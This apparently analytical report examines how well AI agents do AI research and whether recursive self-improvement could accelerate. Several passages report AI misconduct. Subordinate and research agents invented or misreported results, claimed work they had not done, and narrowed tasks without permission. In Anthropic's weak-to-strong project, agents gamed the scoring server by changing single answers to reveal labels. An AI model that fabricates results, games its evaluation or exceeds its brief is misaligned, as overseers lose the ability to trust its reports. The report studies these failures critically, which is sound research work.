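Dishonesty was not the main problem. The Personas agent overturned its own main claim by testing a rival method with the same training budget. The main agent also caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result.

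### A second model and the limits of two cases

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, so little remained for testing the best one at scale. The agent's paper again lacked a new contribution and a sufficiently large experiment. It did use a real dataset with a shift in the data, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. Kirgis and colleagues describe the paper's faults but report no score from the original authors.

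Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question with their own approach. In a side comment, the Personas grader, David Africa, wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". It would be unfair to mark the paper down for that. But most of the graders' objections, such as the circular word count, hold whichever approach one prefers.

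A more serious gap is that no person did the task under the same conditions. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, and many good researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. But the agents didn't run out of time or money, and a person with most of a week left would probably have explored for more than five hours. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

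Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly on its own. They included collaborators who disagree with them and released the reviews and one project's logs. They plan to repeat the evaluations regularly and to include Opus 5 and Fable 5 in the next runs.

### Newer agents on scientists' questions

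Until those runs appear, the closest evidence on newer models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would have to show. The 15 projects can all be done on a computer and come from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. In about half, the agent has no number to improve and must decide which experiment would answer the question.

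None of the 135 papers from nine agents met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common faults were claims of work the agent had not done and numbers that did not match its own logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

The standard was strict, since one unmet item on the integrity list was enough to fail a paper. But the agents knew all the conditions in advance and could work as long as they liked, taking about 14 hours per paper on average. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the model that came out best, so a different judge needs to check its lead. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely backtracked and made the task smaller without permission. The first two weaknesses closely resemble those in the shadow evaluations,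 although the scientists had already chosen the direction.

### When a program keeps the score

Agents have done much better on research problems that come with a score. The best-known case is Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in detail. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check every answer. The project imitates this situation with two small models. A weak one with 0.5 billion parameters labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger one with 4 billion has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

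recovered share = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and s is its accuracy when trained with the method under test. If the weak model got 60 per cent right and the strong one could reach 80, a method that brought the strong model to 75 would recover 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and did worse when given a fixed workflow. Without one, they often ran a quick, small test of an assumption before committing to a full training run.

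The comparison is biased towards the agents in two ways. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them optimise against the test data. Some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

The methods also transferred unevenly. One also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team tried a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, which was below the record, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, so the failure may reflect their attempt more than the method.

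Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents crowded into a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the real question is when machines can propose their own research directions effectively.

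*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) suggests that agents may already need less help choosing a research direction. The agents, which reduced bad behaviour in small models, started each of 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference either.

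The apparent contradiction with the earlier project may come from differences between the two tests. The agents in the later study used a newer model and began every run with a shared survey of the research literature, so they always had human ideas to draw on. They followed that literature closely. For flattery, 98 per cent of the proposed methods were variations on an approach from one 2023 paper. When the team accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the methods became more novel than the human ideas, but the benefit was inconsistent. In a separate conversational test, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

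Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the search optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and it covered only ten kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the company's full training.

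In both projects, people made the hardest judgments before the agents started, when they decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose and validated several benchmarks for each kind of bad behaviour, and they note that agents have nothing to work towards if a failure has no benchmark. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from ideas and experiments to the design of good evaluations.

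### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested a smaller kind of judgment, the choice of what to do next in an investigation. Its researchers often work with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour in sessions between January and March 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked each model for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

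Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Mythos Preview's 64 per cent win rate is easier to misread than the trend, because the test covered only moments when the researcher is known to have chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, it would win half of all comparisons only if about 68 per cent of researchers' decisions were detours, and most researchers probably choose badly less often than that.

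The judge also compared written suggestions, and nobody carried out the model's choice. In the Stanford study of research ideas, proposals that read well often failed when people built them. The evaluation didn't compare Claude with a second person either. A colleague who comes to a problem fresh may spot a wrong turn that the person doing the work has missed, and Claude had the same advantage.

### Peer review as a test

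Some developers submit AI-written papers to peer review to judge their quality. The best-documented case is The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned.

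This workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Three papers with a 70 per cent chance each would get at least one acceptance 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³), so one success in three is no better than an average set of submissions would achieve. The team also picked the most promising results by hand at each stage, and its own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The system's models are now old, so its low success rate is weak evidence about current agents, but an acceptance is still hard to interpret.

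Much of the difficulty in judging results comes from the reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Reviewers with a few hours per paper may also miss an error that someone who had worked on the question for months would spot at once. In addition, a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

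AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers but make different mistakes. Lu and colleagues report that their Automated Reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent for both. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so two reviewers can get the same score while making different errors. On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52 per cent of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 17 per cent of the accepted ones. Human reviewers at NeurIPS wrongly accepted 17 per cent and wrongly rejected 52 per cent. A research system that relies on this Automated Reviewer to catch its own weak papers would miss about half of them.

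AI reviews may still show where AI papers are weak. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and methods. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read the five resulting papers twice each. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the design of the experiment, so an agent that picks such questions will produce correct papers from which readers learn little.

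### Does progress depend on judgment?

Anthropic and its critics broadly agree that agents are much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research, but they disagree about how much this limits progress. Anthropic itself raises the main objection, which is that humans still choose the problems, and that part of the work may matter most.

Its reply begins with the claim that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is a fair description of much of the field, but small changes like MiniMax's sliding window need judgment too.

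Anthropic says Claude excels at this cycle of scaling, breaking and fixing. The evidence for this is strong where a program can check the result, as with kernels or the share of a gap recovered. It is much weaker where an agent has to notice for itself that something has broken. In the shadow evaluations, agents misread failed tests and kept going with bad designs. But those agents had to write an original paper, while a company building models may be satisfied with a change that works, even if it is unoriginal. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit the pace of AI development.

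If these two claims are right, progress depends mainly on how many experiments a company can run and how fast. Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether research needs taste or just diversity. If taste only means picking directions that turn out well, a large team of agents could try many directions and keep the ones that work.

Testing many ideas when few succeed works if each test takes little compute. Suppose one idea in a hundred succeeds and each test takes two GPU-hours. Finding a success takes 200 GPU-hours on average. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas succeed five times in a hundred, would need only 40, but saving 160 GPU-hours would hardly justify her salary. If each test takes 10,000 GPU-hours, the same improvement in taste saves 800,000. Wen and colleagues' training runs each took less than two hours on small models. Taste is worth far more in architecture research,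 where small tests often mislead.

A more cautious version of Anthropic's argument is that if agents do most of the work, people can spend their time setting directions, and each person can steer more research than before. This version doesn't require Claude to have any taste. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that agents will bring quick progress where success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to broad or explosive progress, because the slowest step limits the whole process. Anthropic accepts that limit too, and gives its own overloaded code reviewers as an example.

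The two sides therefore differ mostly over how large the slow steps are. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, but gives no measurement to support this. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect other bottlenecks, some of which nobody has noticed because they don't slow research yet. But their distinction between efficiency and broad progress is hard to maintain, because a company that halves the computing a training run needs can train a larger model with the same chips or run twice as many experiments.

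Anthropic's last argument is that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test results suggest this, but only for small decisions. Training a model to have better judgment would also require a reliable way to recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues see some hope in the AI reviews, which repeatedly rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same.

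## When a system counts as improving itself

An AI system with good research judgment would not necessarily be improving itself. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, and two METR researchers found agreement only that it involves feedback from a model's capabilities to later improvements in models (METR, 2026). Some writers count any such feedback, a definition loose enough to cover almost any technology, since engineers use computers to design better computers. Others require growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs without people. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and no such system exists yet.

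### Three tests

To judge whether a system counts as self-improving, it helps to check separately what the system changes, what people still do, and whether the changes make the system better at improving itself.

A system passes the target test if its output changes that same system or its successor. Whether it passes depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Editing an agent's scaffold changes the agent but not the model inside it. The boundary can also enclose a whole company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that agents, people, automatic tests and computers can together form a process that improves itself, even if no program in it rewrites its own code.

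The human-steps test lists the essential work that people still do. Someone has to choose the problem, propose a change, build it, write the test, judge the result and decide whether to use it. A process that would stop or go wrong without a person at one of these steps is not autonomous. But a remaining human step doesn't prove that AI systems can't do it, because people may keep a step by choice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants automated research to keep people in the process and expects progress to depend increasingly on how far companies trust their monitoring (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

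The returns test, the hardest to pass, requires the improved system to make better improvements than the old one did. A model that gains ten points on a history exam has improved, but it may be no better at research. The cleanest check is to give the old and new versions the same improvement task with the same budget and compare their results.

In this report's terms, the target test is about self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement has to pass all three.

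### Models that improve other models

ASI-Arch fails the target test because it did not change the models that designed its attention layers, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The search only trained small models that used those layers. o3 and GPT-4.1 would have contributed to their own successors only if OpenAI had trained a later model with one of the layers.

In a more recent experiment, one model also changed another rather than itself. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, edit the parameters of a much smaller model that kept repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to a single pattern in the small model's internal activity and weakened it in two layers. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that the edit changed 0.016 per cent of the parameters and raised the score on a 500-problem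 mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Astra could not improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. This suggests that it had repaired one fault, not found a general way to improve models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna is harder to classify because OpenAI makes both models. Luna is smaller than Sol and isn't its successor, so Sol fails the target test if the system is the model alone. If the system is the whole company, Sol may have helped its successor indirectly, because researchers could have spent the weeks they saved on the next large model. The public claim is too vague to support a firmer conclusion, since "helped" could mean that Sol chose the training data or that it restarted crashed jobs.

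### Systems that change their own software or training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, passes the target test. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the best ones. One result sped up part of the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. People chose that part of the training as a problem to work on, wrote the scoring test and decided to use the result.

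The benefit of such a gain is small and indirect. If an operation takes up 5 per cent of a training run's time and becomes 25 per cent faster, the run gets 1 per cent shorter. The company can then train the same model slightly sooner or a slightly larger model for the same money. The next Gemini model may propose better programs than the last one, but nearly all of that improvement will have come from other sources.

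The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, changes its own scaffold. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents according to their scores on two coding benchmarks.

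This system has a stronger case than AlphaEvolve for passing the returns test, because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at making those edits. Zhang and colleagues also found that the full system beat a version without self-modification. But some parts of the search never change, and neither does the language model inside the agents, so the gains can only come from using that model more effectively.

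In SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a language model writes its own training data and then trains on it. An ordinary optimizer computes the changes to the model's parameters. The researchers also reward the model for writing data that raises its score after training, so it gets better at the data-writing step. They designed the reward and the training procedure, and they chose the tasks.

### A model that edits its own weights

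*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fewer parts separate the editor from the thing it edits. The experiment used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, or weights. The model first gets a summary of how it fails on practice mathematics problems. It can then write Python code that reads and changes its own parameters, and it can run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. In each test, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems from the same random starting points. The software blocks optimizers and gradients, the quantities an optimizer uses to determine which way to move each parameter, so ordinary training is impossible.

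In one session, 80.5 per cent of the model's answers had run out of tokens, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it did not know when to stop. It then compared its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token, in 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had not. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction u, rescaled to length 1. It weakened whatever a layer writes along that direction:

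W ← W − 0.05 · uuᵀW

Here W is one of the layer's output matrices, and uuᵀW is the part of its output that points along u, so the edit removes 5 per cent of that part. The model first tried late layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, but these edits did harm in its tests. The same kind of edit at layer 8 raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had the software test each edit once, on problems the model could not otherwise use, before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions under this rule, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. These gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on 490 new problems, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit simply added 0.5 to the setting that controls how quickly memory fades in each linear-attention layer.

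With that edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one example, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from stopping endless repetition, the same fault that Astra fixed in the smaller model. There is little sign that the model became better at mathematics.

Fan and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is true of the model in use, but every session started from the original parameters and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the gains do not build on each other. Three unrelated gains would also appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The returns test requires an edited model to run the next session, which they leave to future work.

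They also tested whether the model could find a fault they had planted. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, and the copy then solved nothing. An undamaged version of the model acted as editor and tried to repair the copy. It found that one matrix contained a value 1,397 times the matrix's median and capped all the extreme values. It also applied the same cap to 19 undamaged matrices. The copy recovered to 33.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.5 for the original. Capping only the faulty matrix would have brought it to 55.0, so the editor identified the fault correctly but lowered accuracy by changing the other matrices. The software did not block access to the original files, although the session's code never opened them.

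Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to themselves. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they base this on one model family and very few sessions per size. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

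| System | What it changed | What people did | Does the improved version make better improvements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | Small test models | Set the goal, baseline and score | No, the models that wrote the designs did not change |
| GPT-6 Astra as editor | A small model | Chose the models and tests | No, Astra did not change |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | A smaller model | The rest of the post-training | Unknown |
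| AlphaEvolve | Part of the training of its own underlying models | Chose the problem, wrote the test, adopted the result | Barely, through saved computing time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Supplied the language model, benchmarks and fixed parts of the search | Some evidence, with the language model fixed |
| SEAL | Its own parameters, through training | Designed the reward, training procedure and tasks | Partly, at writing training data |
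| Qwen3.5-27B | Its own parameters, directly | Built the session software, chose the problems and final test | Untested |

### From automated research to acceleration

Each system that passes the target test runs its own small loop. Forecasts of very rapid progress concern a larger loop, in which a company's AI systems do research that produces better models, which then do more research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines.

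Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine a more measurable claim in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds more researchers or training compute. They define an intelligence explosion, which is much more extreme, as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. The argument for a self-sustaining acceleration has several premises, each open to objection.

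The argument for a self-improvement loop begins with the claim that AI systems can do much of the work of AI research. The evidence for this is good for engineering and weak for judgment, but the loop can start before automation is complete, because partial help also speeds up research. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would pass the target test, because it would be building its own successor, and no essential step would require a human. It could still fail the returns test if each successor were harder to build than the last.

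More research effort must then lead to better algorithms. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and data may be a further limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering is probably a one-off gain, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but AI systems may be able to produce some other kinds of training material themselves.

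Better algorithms must also make models more capable without more training compute. Many improvements help large models more than small ones, which casts doubt on this premise. In an extreme case, capability would be min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A rises from 10 to 1,000 and T stays at 10, capability stays at 100. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models, and they might find other kinds if their supply of chips stopped growing.

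Finally, more capable models must speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies this return on reinvested intelligence, which I. J. Good took for granted, as the key issue. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a counterexample with strongly diminishing returns, as in chess. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, it will be roughly T · log T after time T. The machine would keep improving itself without an explosion, since its intelligence would grow by a factor of 2.3 between year 100 and year 200, while steady progress would double it.

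Experience in other industries supports this objection. From agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several prominent researchers think agents have reached only the low-hanging fruit.

METR has tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where few easy improvements remained. Earlier entries had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimates that each one per cent of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a recent, highly optimised entry and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made only small contributions. The test covers training one small model,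 though, and stronger agents may find harder improvements.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, because every capability it can measure has kept following the same curve. But companies have added researchers and chips throughout that period, so the curve cannot show whether the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if those inputs stopped growing.

### When gains run out

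Whether the loop fades out depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose AI systems help to produce a model that scores 20 points higher, and the better model then helps to add 10 more, then 5, then 2.5. The rounds never end, but the total never exceeds 40 points:

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 / (1 − ½) = 40

If the first gain is g and each round yields r times the previous gain, the total is g / (1 − r) as long as r is below 1. With a first gain of 20 points and r at 0.9, the total is 200 points, so a loop can matter a great deal even if its gains shrink. If r is 1, every round adds another 20 points and the total has no limit. If r is 1.1, the gains grow from 20 to 22 to 24.2 and so on.

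The time each round takes matters too. If every round takes a year, a ratio of 1.1 produces acceleration, but capability is still finite at any date. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models have neglected the time per round, and that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than those models imply. It also describes a wide range of cases in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

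### A model of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues express the loop in a form that researchers can test with data. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Greater efficiency raises capability, C, which helps researchers find further efficiency improvements. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the other rises by 1 per cent.

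There are two routes from today's efficiency to tomorrow's improvements. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and more capable AI helps to find them. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the two routes together have an elasticity above 1:

ε(A → improvements) + ε(C → improvements) · ε(A → C) > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage each year. If it is below 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

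Nobody can measure all of these links directly, so Cunningham and colleagues combine human work, AI work and experiments into a single "research effort". The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. They assume both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and use the relationship between that score and training compute to estimate the last term at 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

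Each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to give Anthropic about 15 per cent more research for the same inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

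The product of the three terms is also r, the ratio of each round's extra gain to the previous round's. Here r is 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56, close to the one half in the example above. It would have to be about 1.8 times as large for the loop to sustain itself. Over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive (e^(16/6.5)), instead of four times.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

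The fourfold gain comes from people's guesses about their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also concerns work with a different model from the one used for the 16-point figure. It measures only how much faster people work, but research effort also includes chips and experiments. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be 4 per cent per point, and the loop would be much further from sustaining itself.

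Other uncertainties could put the result above the threshold. The estimate spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, but AI was of little use to researchers at the start of that period. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would amount to about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return has been rising, so the past average may understate the return from the next model.

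The assumed return to research is just as important. The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. For the whole process, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5 times a year and a more recent one of 10. If efficiency grows tenfold each year while research effort still triples, the return rises from 1 to 2.1. The product of the three terms is then about 1.2, so the same calculation implies self-sustaining acceleration.

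Research effort has probably grown faster as well, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the better one to use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort rose much more than threefold, each unit of it produced less progress. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak thus depends on the ratio of two growth rates, and neither has been known precisely since coding agents came into wide use.

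A separate argument in the same paper allows a check that doesn't rely on surveys. Under some standard economic assumptions, the extra research effort per unit of capability equals γ · S, where S is the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, S would have to exceed 51 per cent to reach the threshold, and if γ is 0.15, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would just miss it. No company has published its S, but a share above half would be a drastic change from current budgets, which go largely to staff and experiments.

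The calculation leaves out economic feedback. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which are used to make better models. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats the software loop as only one of several. Cunningham and colleagues set the economic loops aside because they are slower, but these loops could push the total past the threshold even if research alone did not. Politics could reduce the total. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

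In their own note on the paper, METR's two researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an earlier August 2025 METR survey, the experts' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent.

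### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be real but end early. Suppose training requires two processes that each take half of the computing time, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that one infinitely fast would only double the overall speed, and any further gain would have to come from the other. Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the agent rewriting it is. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably help some parts of model development much more than others.

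A spurt of progress may also raise only some abilities. The loop needs models that are good at finding better algorithms, and these could become much better at optimisation, programming and mathematics while their other abilities improve slowly. But a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and other abilities would then improve faster too.

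AI help should have the largest effect where checking a result takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues give faster inference (running finished models) as a likely example, and new architectures as a case where checking takes a lot. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training was easy to check because a program could time the new code against the old. Testing a new attention layer may require a large training run, which a more capable model cannot shorten unless it can predict the result.

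## What "acceleration" means and how it is calculated

The estimate that the self-improvement loop is still too weak depends heavily on one figure, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. People use figures like this to describe at least four different quantities, and a team can score high on one and low on another.

Suppose an agent cuts the time an engineer needs to write a GPU kernel from ten hours to two, a fivefold speed-up on one task. The engineer still has to attend meetings and wait for training runs, so her team finishes only three times as many kernels and experiments a month. Many of the extra experiments lead nowhere, so the number of changes that improve a model only doubles. These changes are also smaller than the team's earlier ones, so the company's models improve only 1.3 times as fast. The numbers are invented, but someone could truthfully describe such a team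 as 5, 3, 2 or 1.3 times as fast, depending on what they measured.

| Quantity | In the example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on one task | 5 | The same task, done by an equally skilled person without AI |
| Output per researcher | 3 | The same people over the same months without AI |
| Useful results per researcher | 2 | The same people and months without AI, with the same standard for "useful" |
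| Rate of progress | 1.3 | The same company with the same staff and chips but no AI |

Comparing work with and without AI is easy to arrange only for a single task. No company runs a second copy of itself without AI, so people often compare with an earlier year instead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's tools and projects also changed in that time, and the amount of code merged doesn't measure how useful the results are. The staff's fourfold figure compares work with and without AI, but they had to imagine the work without it.

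Measuring useful results requires a unit, such as METR's one per cent of training speed on the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that each unit took roughly $2,500 of human work at $150 an hour, according to both interviews with two of the most active contributors and a language model's estimate. METR calls the figure very uncertain, but it can be used to compare what people and agents spend on the same gain, however much code they write. Equal gains may still not mean equal progress, because if agents find mostly easy improvements, as Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model suggests, people might have found the same ones a few weeks later.

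Measuring only task time also misses changes in what people do and learn. AI may let scientists explore more options without finishing any project sooner, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026). It cites an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median completeness of their work more than doubled, but their median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. People who understand their code less well may take longer to find later faults in it.

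### Amdahl's law

Take a project that needs one unit of time without AI. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part takes p/s, so the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. The law is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. If work that takes 60 per cent of a project's time becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the rest would take as long as before, and the project would run only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

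Making agents faster therefore soon matters less than enabling them to do more kinds of work. With s still at 10, raising p from 60 to 90 per cent increases the speed-up from 2.2 to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model, in which more efficient AI gets more research work out of each chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

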